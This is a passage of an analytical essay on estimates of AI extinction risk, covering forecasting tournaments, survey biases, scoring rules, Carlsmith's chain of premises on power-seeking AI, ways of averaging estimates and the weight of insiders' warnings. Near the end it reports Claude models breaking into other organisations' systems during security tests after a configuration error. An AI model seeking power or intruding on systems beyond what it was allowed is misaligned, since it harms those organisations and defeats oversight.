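The same institute had earlier organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters from June to October 2022. Most of the experts specialised in a subject relevant to humanity's survival, such as AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then exchanged reasons in teams and updated their forecasts.

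Tournaments normally reward accuracy, but they can't do so when the question is whether humanity will die out by 2100, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore also had participants predict what other forecasters would say, and scored those predictions. This gives participants an incentive to think hard about other views, but it can't show whether those views are right, and a group with a shared blind spot would score well.

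Karger, the institute's research director, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers distinguished extinction from catastrophe, which they defined by the same 10% death toll that LEAP later used. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from all causes combined by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

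The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%, half their median for extinction from all causes. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters are an obvious authority on extinction risk. Superforecasters earned their name by predicting events a year or two away, mostly in politics and economics, where they soon learned whether they were right. The experts know more about particular dangers, but people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it.

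Estimates seem to depend heavily on which specialists are asked. In 2026 the median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The tournament's experts had put it at 20% in 2022, without assuming rapid progress. The later estimate is lower even though AI advanced enormously in between, possibly because LEAP's experts are mainly prominent scientists, economists and policy researchers, few of whom study existential risk for a living.

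In September 2025 the institute published an assessment of the tournament's short-term predictions whose outcomes were known. *Forecasting Research Institute*, a page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that relies partly on machine-written summaries, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI developments that then occurred, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more severely.

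LEAP's panel also tended to underestimate near-term AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI had outpaced most of the panel's near-term expectations on such tests.

LEAP's experts think faster AI progress would be more dangerous, as their answers for the rapid scenario show. If the tournament's superforecasters reasoned the same way, their underestimate of AI's speed probably made their 1% estimate of extinction risk too low by their own standards. Fast progress could still turn out to be safe, so underestimating its speed doesn't necessarily mean underestimating its danger.

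### How wording changes the answer

An experiment that the institute published in 2023 tested how wording affects estimates. Members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

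People seem to favor whole numbers when they answer on a percentage scale. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% to express only that, without meaning that it would happen in one of every hundred or every twenty such centuries. With the "1 in X" format, respondents can easily go below 1% by adding a zero. The examples give them a sense of scale, since someone who learns the odds of a lightning strike and thinks extinction is less likely has to choose a lower probability.

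The second group received both the format and the examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the effect. The lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate, because examples of very rare events may pull people towards tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale pulls them towards large ones. But the experiment does show that many respondents had no settled probability in mind before they were asked.

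Specialists are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them may be much smaller. LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% in one scenario, which suggests panelists don't treat 1% as the lowest possible answer. The problem is more serious in mass surveys of AI researchers, most of whom have no practice in forecasting and spend about a minute on each question.

Even experts can give very different answers to two versions of nearly the same question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that can do every task better than people could presumably do every job, yet the second date is 69 years later. Perhaps respondents thought of particular jobs, such as nursing, and found it harder to imagine a machine doing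 them. The wording had this effect even though automation is closer to the researchers' expertise than extinction is.

Strong wording in a survey question can also lower agreement. IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* describes an earlier survey in which 36% of respondents found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". Some who disagreed said they would have agreed with less extreme wording, and the organisers concluded that 36% understated how many researchers were seriously concerned. But a higher share agreeing with milder wording would have shown concern about a milder event.

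### Non-response, rounding and averages

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, a common response rate among busy professionals, so the views of the other 85% are unknown. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even at 51%, those respondents made up only about 8% of everyone invited. The share among all invited researchers could therefore range from 8%, if every nonrespondent put the risk below 10%, to 93%, if every nonrespondent put it at 10% or higher. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone is not enough to determine where the true share falls between them.

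The organisers looked for signs of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that, say, one region or career stage distorted the result. It can't rule out that, within each group, worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones, because nobody knows how worried those who didn't reply were.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows how different a self-selected group can be. Three-quarters of the participants in the 2025 forecasting survey it examines gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes like human extinction. Epoch AI characterises them as something like junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research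 skills were mostly accurate, which suggests that they know AI well, but predicting next year's test scores is a different task from predicting whether humanity survives.

Most people also round their answers to figures such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and hardly ever give 7% or 13%. Rounding 12% to 10% changes the estimate little, but rounding 0.2% to 1% makes it five times as high, and rounding 0.2% to 0 rules out extinction altogether.

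The median is the middle answer when all answers are ranked, and it can change sharply when people round their estimates. If many people say 5% and many say 10%, with almost nobody in between, a small shift of opinion can move the median from one to the other. This may partly explain why the median for the AI Impacts question on loss of control was double the median for the general question. The means differed much less, at 16.2% for the general question and 19.4% for the one on loss of control.

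The mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) has a different weakness, because a few high answers can raise it sharply. Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 75%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 16%, both close to the real survey's results. Without the two highest answers, the mean would fall to 6%, while the median would stay at 5%. A newspaper could accurately report either that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or that AI researchers on average put it at 16%.

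The median describes the typical respondent better, but it doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are. If the two most worried researchers in the example had said 11% instead of 50% and 75%, the median would have been the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are medians, so they could stay the same even if a sizeable minority of its experts became far more alarmed about AI.

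## What a stated probability of extinction means

When Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction above 10%, he is stating how strongly he believes it will happen. He can't calculate the figure from past cases, because we have no record of other civilisations building superintelligence and either surviving or dying out. Much of the dispute over such estimates is about how much weight a statement of belief deserves.

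### Probability as a degree of belief

A car insurer estimates probabilities by counting. If 4 in 100 similar drivers crashed last year, the insurer can put a new customer's risk at about 4% and check that estimate against next year's claims. For an event that has never happened, a probability expresses a degree of belief and is called a subjective probability. It runs from 0, for someone certain that the event won't happen, to 1, for someone certain that it will.

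Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% thinks it is just as likely as drawing the red ball at random from an urn with one red ball and nine white ones. If extinction seems more likely to them than that, their probability is above 10%. Many people would find this comparison hard to make. If the urn held a hundred balls, they might be unable to choose between 3 red ones and 30.

A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another, so they can't consider extinction more probable than existential catastrophe, which includes extinction. But this is a weak requirement, because one person can put the probability of extinction at 0.01% and another at 90% without either being inconsistent.

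### Calibration and scoring rules

Weather forecasters make so many predictions that anyone can check them against what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they said 70%, and likewise for every other probability they give. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who said 30% every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

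Scoring rules measure how well calibrated and how informative a set of forecasts is. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 80%, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they say 100% instead, they can expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. The logarithmic score has the same property but penalizes false certainty much more harshly. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

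None of this works for extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, survival is weak evidence about who was right. If people are still here in 2036, a forecast of 10% would score 0.01 and a forecast of 1% would score 0.0001. The second score is better, but both forecasters thought survival much more likely than extinction. An observer who had found the two estimates equally credible should then favour the lower one by 0.99 to 0.90, or about 52% to 48%.

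More extreme forecasts are easier to discredit. Suppose a reader considers Marcus Williams's reported estimate of 70% within three years and a rival estimate of 1% equally likely to be right. If humanity survived until 2029, the reader should then give Williams's estimate only about a 23% chance of being the right one. But Williams assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so the forecast would no longer apply if either happened.

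The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters' records on other questions are not a good basis for trusting their extinction estimates either. One reason is that skill on those questions may not carry over to predicting extinction. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.

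Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that forecasting scores barely penalize overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and each mistake worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0001, which is far less than the effect of luck. They calculate that telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

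Those totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the Brier score. A test of only rare events could be much shorter. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high, because 300 correct estimates of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling such overestimates undetectable. Their point about skill is harder to answer, since none of the 300 events would resemble human extinction.

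### Ten per cent over ten years

A probability of extinction is hard to interpret without a period of time. Suppose the risk is 10% over ten years and the same each year. The chance of surviving all ten years is 0.9, so the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. The yearly risk is therefore about 1.05%.

If that rate continued until 2100, 74 years after 2026, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9⁷·⁴, or about 54%. Someone could thus turn "10% this decade" into "more likely than not this century" just by assuming a constant rate, without any new information about AI. If the risk instead halved each decade, the total by 2100 would be about 19%. If all the danger lay in the first few years of superintelligence, and those years came before 2036, the total would stay at 10%.

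Assuming that risk is spread evenly over time can also exaggerate the gap between two estimates. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the median expert's 3% in the 2022 tournament comes to about 0.4% per decade, roughly one twenty-fifth of Hubinger's minimum. But the experts may have expected most of the risk to fall within one or two decades, in which case the real gap is smaller.

A risk of 10% over a decade also doesn't imply a risk of 1% this year. Someone might put this year's risk at 0.1%, because existing models are too weak to take over, and the combined risk for the other nine years at 9.9%, which still gives about 10% for the decade. Hubinger seems to hold a similar view, since he considers the risk from current models low. Showing that today's chatbots can't kill everyone therefore doesn't refute his position.

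Data about existing AI cannot settle the question either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI, as one might from deaths in terrorist attacks. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from existing AI.

### Conditional estimates and chains of steps

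Christiano's forecast of losing control is a conditional probability, because it applies only if somebody builds superintelligence without better alignment. The overall risk is that forecast multiplied by the chance that somebody does so, plus the risk from cases where nobody does.

Forecasters can also split a disaster into a chain of necessary steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. If there are five steps and each has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If each has a probability of 0.6, the chance is 8%. Moderate disagreement about every step can therefore produce overall estimates that differ by a factor of four.

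Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that people permanently lose power to misaligned AI by 2070. His argument has six premises, and the probability he gives each one assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
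| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power would help it, and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
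| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was inclined to add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, and in May 2022 raised the estimate to more than 10%. The figures include futures in which people survive but are disempowered. They also leave out misuse, so they are not estimates of extinction from AI in general.

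The 5.1% estimate assumes a 35% chance that nobody can build such AI by 2070. A reader who is sure that somebody can would get 7.9% from the other five premises, and a reader who accepts the first three premises would get 25% from the remaining three. Newspapers could therefore report a 5% or a 25% risk from the same beliefs. Many readers will also find 65% too low for the first premise, given how far AI has come since 2021.

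The total is not very stable either. When Carlsmith put low and high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and which considerations were most on Carlsmith's mind. Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three steps instead of six, and again as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. Each version gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because Carlsmith was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

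A well-known objection is that long chains produce answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump won the nomination.

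Yudkowsky thinks people who build such chains rarely adjust enough for the earlier steps. A candidate who has won four unlikely victories is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so the chance of a fifth should rise. He says people also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because they hesitate to give very high probabilities, adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes a similar complaint about a blogger's five-stage argument, where even 90% at every stage gives a total of only 59%.

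Carlsmith knew of the objection and made every premise conditional on the ones before it. But the later conditions are still hard to imagine vividly. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has proved difficult and people have failed to act on earlier warnings. Someone who pictured that world might give the fifth premise 70% instead of 40%, which would raise the total to 9%.

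Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, because the chance that A and B both happen is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that chains of probabilities can mislead, but thought that refusing to split a claim could hide how many things have to be true at once. A forecaster's estimate will be too high if they forget a necessary step and too low if they forget an alternative route to the outcome.

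Chains of premises are probably more useful for finding a disagreement than for settling on a number. A critic can say which of Carlsmith's six premises looks wrong, and he published them mainly to make that kind of debate easier.

### Combining several people's estimates

Suppose five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.2% and their median is 5%. Statisticians sometimes use a third summary, the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying the five people's odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.036, which converts back to a probability of 3.5%.

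The table shows what happens to each summary when one person changes their mind.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.001, 1, 5, 10, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.4% |

In the first row, the most worried person's answer contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points, whereas dividing the lowest answer by 100 hardly changes the mean. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very low and very high answers. A single answer of 0 would make it 0 regardless of the other answers, which is a drawback when people round small probabilities down to 0.

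The right average depends on why the five people disagree. If one of them must be exactly right and nobody has any idea which, the mean is the correct probability. The geometric mean suits cases where everyone's estimate is off by some unknown factor, because it treats being ten times too high much like being ten times too low. A contributor to the discussion of *Dissolving AI risk*, an essay about uncertainty in such estimates, saw sound reasons to start with the geometric mean of odds but thought the simple mean was reasonable too. A headline figure of 13% or 3.5% can therefore depend as much on the choice of average as on anyone's view of AI. No formula helps if all five people share the same mistake, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to pooling forecasts of extinction.

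### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from asteroids quite well. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they extrapolate how often large ones occur. They use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with estimates of AI risk. People have looked for comparable events in the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps predict whether somebody will build superintelligence or lose control of it. There is also no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk.

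Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found few quantitative models and mostly the kind of speculation anybody might offer about superintelligent machines.

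They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. In a footnote, they accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't help a government judge how large the risk is, since overestimating and underestimating it both matter.

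With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction corresponds to an expected 80 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. A government that multiplied probabilities by lives could justify drastic measures with the first figure and far less with the second, but no available evidence can distinguish between the two probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

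Some of the people who give the estimates agree that the evidence is thin. Hinton's "wild guess" remark to CNN applied to his own estimate too, and he added that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports. He had called his estimate a wild guess before. According to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% on that occasion, and thought nearly all experts could agree only that the true figure was above 1% and very likely below 99%.

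Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, treats this lack of evidence as a reason to stop making such estimates. Asked about Hinton's estimate in September 2026, he called it "not grounded on science" and said such predictions were hurtful, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). Huang and Hinton hardly disagree about the evidence, since Hinton never presented his range as the result of a calculation. Huang also called the record of AI doomers "horrible", but a forecast for 2036 can't be checked yet. Huang also made a forecast when he said he expects AI to broadly benefit society, though he gave no number.

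The usual reply to the sceptics is that people who decline to state a probability still have to act on one. Carlsmith observes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even without an explicit forecast. Suppose a flood would destroy a house worth $250,000, and the owner turns down insurance that costs $500 a year. If the owner cares only about average costs, refusing makes sense only if the chance of a flood is below 0.2% a year. Similarly, a government that lets AI companies proceed at full speed is acting as if the risk is too low to justify slowing them down.

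Even people who reject numerical estimates make comparisons that imply limits on them. Scribner reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any estimate a wild guess but also thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This implies that his probability of doom is well below whatever probability he would give a nuclear holocaust.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This avoids the need for an exact figure. But it also rules out burdensome precautions that would be worthwhile only if the risk were high, so it in effect assumes that the risk is not that high. One reader commented under their essay that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be large. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI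 development are likely to increase the risk. This is a confident forecast about a risk they consider too uncertain to forecast.

Supporters of the argument about bets sometimes overstate what it shows. We can infer from the insurance decision that the owner's probability is below 0.2%, but not whether the owner is right. Similarly, the need to decide doesn't make an estimate of 10% any better founded than one of 3%. How much this matters depends on the precaution. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%, a government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 3% or 10%. If it is worthwhile only above 5%, the right decision depends on which figure is correct, and nobody knows how to settle that.

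### Amodei's objection to the dice

Amodei instead objects to such numbers because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. In his November 2026 essay, he recalled that people used to imagine building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster, as some still do. He thought this was "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". In his view, the risk can never be exactly zero, but the right choices could make it very small.

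Another comparison with asteroids comes from a different reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, and a forecaster who expected them to succeed would put the risk of extinction close to 0%. That estimate would not mean that nobody needs to prepare. The forecaster could avoid this confusion by estimating the risk if nobody acted. There is no such baseline for AI, because AI exists only through human action, and companies already try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons.

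The objection rules out treating p(doom) as a fixed property of the technology, as one-sixth is of a fair die, but p(doom) can still be a degree of belief that takes into account the forecaster's uncertainty about what people will do. Amodei has himself put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 2% if companies and governments act carefully and 30% if they don't, and considers the two equally likely. Their overall estimate is 16%. If a new law convinced them that the chance of careful behaviour had risen to 90%, their estimate would fall to 4.8%, even though they had learned nothing new about AI and their first estimate had not been a mistake. If the 16% estimate had alarmed legislators into passing that law, people might later remember it as a false alarm.

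## How much weight insiders' warnings deserve

Few people can judge the risk of extinction for themselves, so most have to decide how far to trust those who say they can. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, but their jobs, colleagues and shares may affect what they believe and are willing to say. Some of these influences probably make their warnings too alarming, and others too mild.

### What insiders can see

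Insiders work with new models before anyone else, so VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless not to take their warnings seriously. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic had a model, Model 2, that it meant to use only inside the company. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, another of the company's leading models. Outsiders could not have known at the time how far the company had come in automating its own work.

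This advantage matters most for claims about how fast AI is improving and how well current alignment methods work, and less for claims about superintelligence, which nobody has seen. On one index of general ability, Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz thinks the real lead was larger, but even a year's lead would be short compared with a ten-year forecast.

Companies don't always know what their own models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in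 August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Private evidence can also be hard to interpret. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they must trust Hubinger's.

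In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra points out that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain than company staff from moving fast. If they could see the evidence, they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.

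### Who becomes an insider

Most of the named insiders who agreed with Coxon worked on safety. People who think AI is harmless seldom choose to work on safety, so a safety team would probably contain many worried people even if the risk were tiny. Their worry is therefore weaker evidence than the same worry would be among randomly chosen engineers. Coxon's is somewhat stronger evidence in this respect, because he didn't work on safety.

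Selection can also make a company's staff look less worried, because people who consider AI extremely dangerous may refuse to work for a company that builds it, or may resign. Selection makes safety teams look more worried than AI researchers in general, but it could make a company's staff as a whole look either more or less worried.

Opinions also spread between people who work closely together. Safety researchers at different companies read the same essays, change jobs within the same few organisations and often know each other, so a mistake can spread among them as quickly as a good argument. These ties extend to the evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

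### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and raise their own value. They also suspect that the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. The timing in September made the suspicion somewhat plausible, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as an attempt to raise a company's valuation. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, and *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He kept his OpenAI shares, but a shareholder trying to raise their price would be unlikely to accuse the company of acting irresponsibly.

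Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is also hard to explain as advertising. A company might boast that its models are dangerous to look powerful, but it has little reason to tell customers and investors that it doesn't know how to make future models safe.

Drake Thomas's offer to burn his equity is weaker evidence because nobody could accept it, so making it cost him nothing. He insisted that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing", but Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still give up their shares once the public sale brought in billions.

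The company's own conduct points both ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange from October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. Amodei listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, including:

- supporting SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular
- filtering biological questions so strictly that it put off customers
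- delaying the release of its Mythos model
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied that the first two were ordinary business from before his call for pacing, and that the policy change gave the company necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

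These sacrifices suggest that Anthropic's leaders are worried about AI, but they don't show how worried, because a company that put the risk at 1% might have done the same. Money could also still influence the leaders' beliefs in a subtler way. Someone who has spent years building AI, and whose savings depend on it, may sincerely come to believe that it is the most important technology in history, and this belief makes both utopia and extinction easier to imagine.

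Shareholders also have a reason to play the danger down, since a frightened government could restrict the product. If executives tone down their fears in public, as Coxon said, their published estimates are lower than their real ones. His account is second-hand, but an executive with customers to reassure might plausibly prefer to say "serious risks" than "a one in four chance".

The people who reject the warnings also have interests. Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's claim as a "doom loop", but the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Nvidia's chief executive told people to stop making such predictions, and Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI.

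Deliberate marketing is therefore a poor explanation for why the staff spoke out in September. They seem to have meant what they said, but they could still be wrong.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose that, before insiders warn the public, a listener gives a 20% probability to the claim that the risk of extinction is at least 10%. (Since the risk is itself a degree of belief, the claim here means that a well-informed and unbiased person would put the risk at 10% or more.) The listener also thinks that insiders would warn the public with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false.

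In 100 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 20, and insiders would warn in 12 of those. It would be false in the other 80, and insiders would warn in 24 of those. The claim would therefore be true in 12 of the 36 situations where insiders warn, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate that the claim is true from 20% to 33%.

The size of the change depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 2 here. The influences described above alter that ratio, as the table illustrates with invented numbers.

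| What the listener assumes | Chance of a warning if the claim is true | If it is false | The listener moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Warnings are publicity, so insiders give them regardless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Mostly worried people take these jobs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Insiders fear for their careers and speak only when strongly convinced | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |

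The second and third rows have nearly the same result, even though the insiders are insincere in one and completely sincere in the other. Showing that a warning isn't marketing therefore adds little to its weight if the insiders would have been worried whether or not the danger was real. In the last row, warnings are rare, but a listener learns a lot from each one.

Applying the same calculation to every new warning can make a listener too confident. In the original example, the odds that the risk is at least 10% start at 1 to 4, and each warning doubles them. Ten warnings would raise the odds to 256 to 1, making the listener 99.6% sure.

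This would be right only if the ten insiders had formed their opinions separately. If they belong to one community that discusses the question until everyone agrees, then either all ten warn the public or none of them does. Ten warnings are then exactly as likely as one would be, both if the claim is true and if it is false, so the listener should stay at 33%. If the ten came from two such communities with no contact between them, the listener's estimate should be 50%, and with three it should be 67%.

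In real communities, people's opinions are partly independent. After one person at Anthropic has warned the public, a listener might expect a colleague to agree with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The colleague's warning would then raise the listener's probability that the claim is true only from 33% to 36%. Hubinger, Marks and Wang all work at Anthropic and responded to the same thread within a day, so their posts are much weaker evidence than three independent warnings. Each post still adds some evidence, because its writer could have disagreed or known of a reason for doubt.

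A careful listener would also consider the insiders who said nothing. With the original numbers, one insider who warns and another who independently chooses not to would together move the listener's estimate only to 22%. Silence is usually less informative than that, since most employees never post about their work, whatever they think.

### Forecasting records

Past accuracy is one possible guide to how much weight insiders' warnings deserve. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it.

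Most of those experts didn't work at frontier AI companies, and there appears to be no comparable public record of forecasts by company staff. But VandeHei and Allen report that insiders say the technology keeps improving faster than they had thought possible, so the insiders, too, seem to have repeatedly underestimated AI's speed. That is a reason to listen when they say that powerful systems may arrive soon, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those systems would kill anyone.

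### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to study why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted entirely of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

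The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people live comfortably under AI rule would not count.

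| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

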